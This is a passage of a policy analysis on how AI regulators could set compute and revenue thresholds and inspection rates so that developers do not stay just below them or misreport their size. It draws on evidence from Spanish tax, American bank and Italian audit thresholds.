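AI inspections take far more staff time than the Spanish unit's checks. The example regulator spends almost five person-years on each full inspection, while the Spanish unit had one specialist auditor for every 240 firms. The Spanish unit checked about 11% of its firms intensively each year, mainly by sending electronic notices when their records did not match. Its results therefore support extending light checks to small AI developers more than extending full inspections to them.

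The number of private firms above the unit's fixed threshold rose from 11,107 in 1995 to 34,923 in 2007, mainly because of inflation and economic growth, while the number of staff hardly changed. If an AI regulator keeps its threshold fixed, its top tier could grow much faster than that.

### American banks near $10 billion

Bank thresholds provide evidence from an industry with fewer, larger firms. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These banks face examinations by a consumer protection agency, a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit card payments, and yearly tests of whether they could survive a crisis.

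*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, examined quarterly reports from banks with $9–11 billion in assets. The share of reports below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77% afterwards. The share of banks just under the line that crossed it and stayed above it for a year fell from 15% to 7%. There was no similar shift among banks with $7–9 billion or $11–13 billion, so the line itself is the likely cause.

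*Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) found that banks bunched at $10 billion and $50 billion, where further rules began, but not at $20 billion or $40 billion, so round numbers alone evidently don't explain the bunching. It weakened after Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018.

Bunching can show how much firms want to avoid a rule, because they won't give up more business to stay below a threshold than the rule would cost them. Alvero and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that the rules cost a bank just above the $50 billion threshold about $4 million a year, far less than banks' own estimates implied. An AI regulator could do the same when developers complain that a threshold is ruinous. However, a firm would also pay to avoid the losses it would face if inspectors found a violation, so strong bunching could mean either that inspections are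 too burdensome or that many firms just below the threshold are breaking the rules.

A threshold that discourages growth isn't always bad, either. Liberty Street Economics points out that very large banks can endanger the whole financial system, so rules that begin at a certain size may usefully restrain their growth. The same argument could apply to a threshold that made developers hesitate before training a more dangerous model, but not if they trained the model anyway and misreported its size.

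### The thresholds in AI laws

AI laws mainly measure size by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and the developer's annual revenue.

| Law | Threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations to train a model | The law presumes systemic risk, so the provider must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | The developer has some duties to publish information |
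| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million | The developer must also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Revenue above $500 million | Developers of frontier models must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |

California's compute threshold is ten times as high as the EU's. A developer whose largest model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train therefore has extra duties in the EU but none under SB 53.

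These thresholds determine a developer's legal duties. No law ties a fixed inspection rate to them, but they are a natural basis for a regulator's own inspection tiers.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use training compute as a proxy for how capable and dangerous a model is. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before the model exists. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry, because few companies can afford training runs large enough to cross it. The paper expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it continues to cover only a few advanced systems.

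Developers can manage or misreport each of these measures. They decide how much computing power to use and keep the records of it. They also have some influence over when and where they record revenue and which legal entities count as part of the company. The laws limit some of this. For example, California counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and both California and the EU count computing power cumulatively, so later training of the same model can push it over the threshold.

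No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found AI developers bunching below any of these thresholds. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because most developers don't publish their training compute and there are too few of them for the usual method of detecting bunching. Suppose the example regulator finds four developers within 10% of a threshold, all of them below it. If each were equally likely to be on either side, this would happen by chance one time in sixteen, or about 6%. Even the most lopsided result possible would narrowly miss the usual 5% standard. The regulator could instead examine the four developers' records.

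Rapid growth should discourage the leading developers from bunching just below a fixed threshold. If a company's largest training run triples in size every year, a run 10% below the threshold is about five weeks of growth away from crossing it. To stay below, the company would have to stop scaling up its runs while its rivals tripled theirs each year. Staying below is more tempting for a company that grows slowly or that can get better models from the same amount of computing power. As training methods improve, a developer may also stay below the threshold without trying to, while its models become as dangerous as those the threshold was meant to catch.

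### How far a developer will go to stay below the line

Suppose being above a revenue threshold costs a developer €3 million a year in paperwork, audits and staff time, and each 1% by which it shrinks costs it €0.4 million in lost profit. A developer 5% above the threshold would lose €2 million by moving below it and save €3 million, so it moves. A developer 10% above would lose €4 million to save the same €3 million, so it stays. The break-even point is 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5% above the threshold.

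Suppose the same €3 million is phased in, starting at zero at the line and reaching the full amount for developers 50% above it. The cost rises by €0.06 million for each 1% above the line. Shrinking by 1% saves €0.06 million but costs €0.4 million, so no developer has a reason to shrink.

Misreporting may be cheaper than shrinking. The following table shows which developers would move below the line if each 1% cost them less:

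| Cost of each 1% reduction | Developers that move with a sudden jump | Developers that move with a gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| €0.4 million | Up to 7.5% above the line | None |
| €0.1 million | Up to 30% above | None |
| €0.05 million | Up to 60% above | Up to 60% above |

The gradual rise doesn't prevent false reporting in the last row because hiding each 1% costs a developer €0.05 million and saves it €0.06 million. A regulator can therefore prevent most real shrinking by phasing in its demands, but it also has to check developers' figures if false ones are cheap and safe to report.

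### Raising inspection rates gradually

A regulator can raise the chance of inspection gradually as developers get further above the line, whereas a legal duty is hard to phase in because a developer either has to publish a safety framework or doesn't. Suppose the example regulator's five large developers are 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 200% above the line. The regulator could give each of the 35 small developers a 13.5% yearly chance of inspection, then raise the chance steadily above the line until it reaches 100% for developers 50% or more above it. The five large developers would face chances of 31%, 48%, 65%, 83% and 100%. This plan takes eight inspections a year on average, which is the regulator's full capacity.

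Compared with yearly visits to all five, this raises each small developer's chance of inspection from about 9% to 13.5%. It still deters the five large ones, which in the earlier example requires a 21% chance. But the regulator no longer visits each of them every year, so it will miss more accidental violations. And a developer less than about 4% above the line would face a chance below 21%, so the threat of inspection would not deter it.

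Several small steps can have some of the same effect as a smooth rise. American bank rules already change at many asset thresholds. For example, banks with less than $3 billion in assets can qualify for less frequent examinations, and those with less than $5 billion file simpler reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*.

In 2019 American regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold for large banks with thresholds at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, each of which added fewer requirements. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) compared bank sizes before and after the change. Fewer banks bunched just below $50 billion, and banks began to cross that threshold about twice as often. But new bunching appeared just below $100 billion, and a small amount appeared below $250 billion.

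Banks that cross $100 billion face new kinds of requirements, such as crisis tests run by the regulator. At $250 billion, most of the changes make those requirements stricter or more frequent. A bank that already has staff for a crisis test probably finds it easier to repeat the test than to prepare for the first one. If AI developers are similar, their regulator could start every kind of inspection in a light form while developers are small, and make it more thorough as they grow. The evidence is thin, though. Only five banks crossed $100 billion under the new rules, and the Cleveland Fed could not study the line at $700 billion because only six banks were near it.

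### Checking developers just below the line

The regulator can also check some of the developers that report revenue or computing power just below the threshold. These checks can be much smaller than a full inspection, because they only have to establish whether the reported figure is correct.

Suppose four developers report revenue slightly below €500 million, and a false figure would save each of them €3 million a year. At this size, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €15 million. If a check has an 80% chance of catching a false figure, each developer must face a 25% chance of being checked each year for the expected fine to equal the saving and make lying unprofitable (0.25 × 0.8 × 15 = 3). Checking one of the four at random each year is enough.

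Developers can evade these checks if they know where the checks begin. Suppose the regulator checks only developers within 10% of the threshold, and hiding each 1% of revenue costs €0.1 million. A dishonest developer can pay another €1 million to report a figure below that band and still gain. The chance of a check should therefore fall gradually as reported size falls, with no second cutoff. Honest developers just below the threshold will also have to answer more questions, which is a reason to keep the check short.

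### Using several criteria

When a law defines large developers by several measures, the definition is easier to avoid if a developer must exceed every threshold than if exceeding one is enough. California's category of large developers requires both high compute and high revenue, so a developer can avoid it by staying below either threshold. If exceeding either were enough, a developer would have to stay below both.

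Spain has a requirement of the first kind. A firm must hire a private auditor if, for two years running, it exceeds two of three limits (revenue of €4.75 million, assets of €2.4 million and 50 employees). Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found only modest bunching at that revenue limit, less than at the tax unit's threshold. The extra criteria may have weakened the incentive to keep revenue low, since a firm below the revenue limit could still need an audit and one above it might not. But the audit also cost only €10,000 to €30,000 a year, so firms may have had less reason to avoid it.

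For AI, a regulator could add thresholds for the number of users or the results of capability tests, and count a developer as large if it exceeds any one threshold. That would bring in the small firms that adapt powerful open-weight models, but also some harmless companies. For example, the maker of a popular chatbot built on a weak model might qualify because of its number of users alone. The regulator would also have to measure more things, and developers could dispute each measurement.

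Requiring a developer to exceed a limit for some time before its status changes has a similar trade-off. American banks had to run the annual stress tests only after their assets had exceeded $10 billion for four quarters in a row. This spares firms that cross the limit briefly by accident, but an AI developer might release two major models during a year-long wait.

### The power to designate a developer

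The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also place a model below that threshold in the systemic-risk group, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using criteria that include the model's capabilities and number of users. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can exempt the model if it agrees.

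This power discourages bunching only if developers expect the Commission to use it. Suppose being above the line costs a developer €3 million, and developers just below it think they have a 10% chance of being designated anyway. Staying below then saves a developer €2.7 million on average. If shrinking costs €0.4 million per 1%, developers up to 6.75% above the line will still shrink to get below it. If the chance of designation were 50%, only those up to 3.75% above would.

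Designation also takes work, because officials must discover that a model is dangerous before they can designate it, and the developer may challenge the decision in court. Wide discretion could also lead to favouritism. A regulator could reduce both problems by publishing which test results normally lead to designation, as long as developers can't easily make their models fail those tests on purpose.

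### Regulating the whole company

Spain's threshold applied to each legal entity, or to companies that paid their taxes jointly, but not to corporate groups in general. A firm with €5 million in revenue could therefore belong to a very large group and still avoid the Large Taxpayers Unit. The 2015 version of the study cites tax office reports that firms divided their business among several entities, which may be one reason the bunching was spread out rather than sharply peaked.

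An AI regulator can avoid this problem by adding up the revenue and computing power of all companies under common control, and by applying safety duties to the whole developer once any of its models crosses a threshold. These measures remove much of the advantage of moving work between companies or keeping one model small. Regulating the developer as a whole also fits the evidence from Texas that a record covering the whole firm deters violations better than a separate record for each plant.

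A revenue threshold has the disadvantage that a company's total size may have little to do with its AI work. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue and a small team of AI researchers would count as large. Adding a compute threshold that companies must also exceed would exclude the supermarket, but it would also let a developer avoid the rule by staying just below either threshold.

### Whether to disclose the cut-off

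Developers need to know the thresholds that determine their legal duties. A regulator could still keep secret the size at which it begins to inspect more often, so that developers can't deliberately stay just below it.

The best evidence for disclosure comes from Italy, where the tax office told small firms how much revenue they had to report to reduce their risk of an audit. Di Gregorio and Paradisi (2022), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million tax files from 2007 to 2016. Shortly before the tax deadline, each firm used official software to calculate the revenue the tax office expected from a business like it. Firms that declared at least that much were exempt from audits under this system.

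In theory, disclosing the threshold could make firms more or less honest. Firms that would have declared less than the expected amount learn that this is risky and may declare more, while firms that would have declared more learn that they are fairly safe and may declare less. Many Italian firms declared almost exactly the expected amount. Di Gregorio and Paradisi estimate that disclosure raised average declared revenue by 6.3 to 7.7% compared with keeping the threshold secret. They used a mathematical model for this estimate because they could not observe the same firms under secrecy.

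A later reform supports the result more directly. From 2011 the tax office introduced better protection for firms above their threshold and closer attention to those below, one sector at a time. Firms originally below the threshold tended to become more honest, and those above it less honest. On average, declared profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years.

In both Spain and Italy, firms bunched at thresholds they knew about. A Spanish firm could escape close monitoring by declaring less revenue, while an Italian firm had to declare more and usually pay more tax. An AI regulator should therefore disclose a cut-off when developers can reach the lightly inspected side only by doing something the regulator wants and can verify. For example, it could promise fewer inspections to developers that let an auditor assigned by the regulator test every new model. It would still have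 to keep some chance of inspecting those developers, because the Italian firms above the threshold became less careful when their protection improved.

The case for disclosing a cut-off is weaker when it is based on size. But keeping it secret weakens deterrence, and there are so few large developers that they could soon work out the cut-off by comparing which of them had been inspected.

The regulator could instead announce a range for the revenue cut-off and draw the exact figure at random after companies have closed their accounts. Suppose the range is €400 million to €600 million, and the regulator promises to inspect every developer above the cut-off yearly. If being above the cut-off costs a developer €3 million, reducing revenue by 1% (€5 million) lowers its chance of being above it by 2.5 percentage points, which saves €0.075 million on average. That is far less than the €0.4 million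 it costs to shrink by 1%, so nobody in the range has a reason to shrink. Developers in the middle of the range would have to prepare for an inspection that might not come. An outside witness would also need to watch the draw, as with the inspection lottery.
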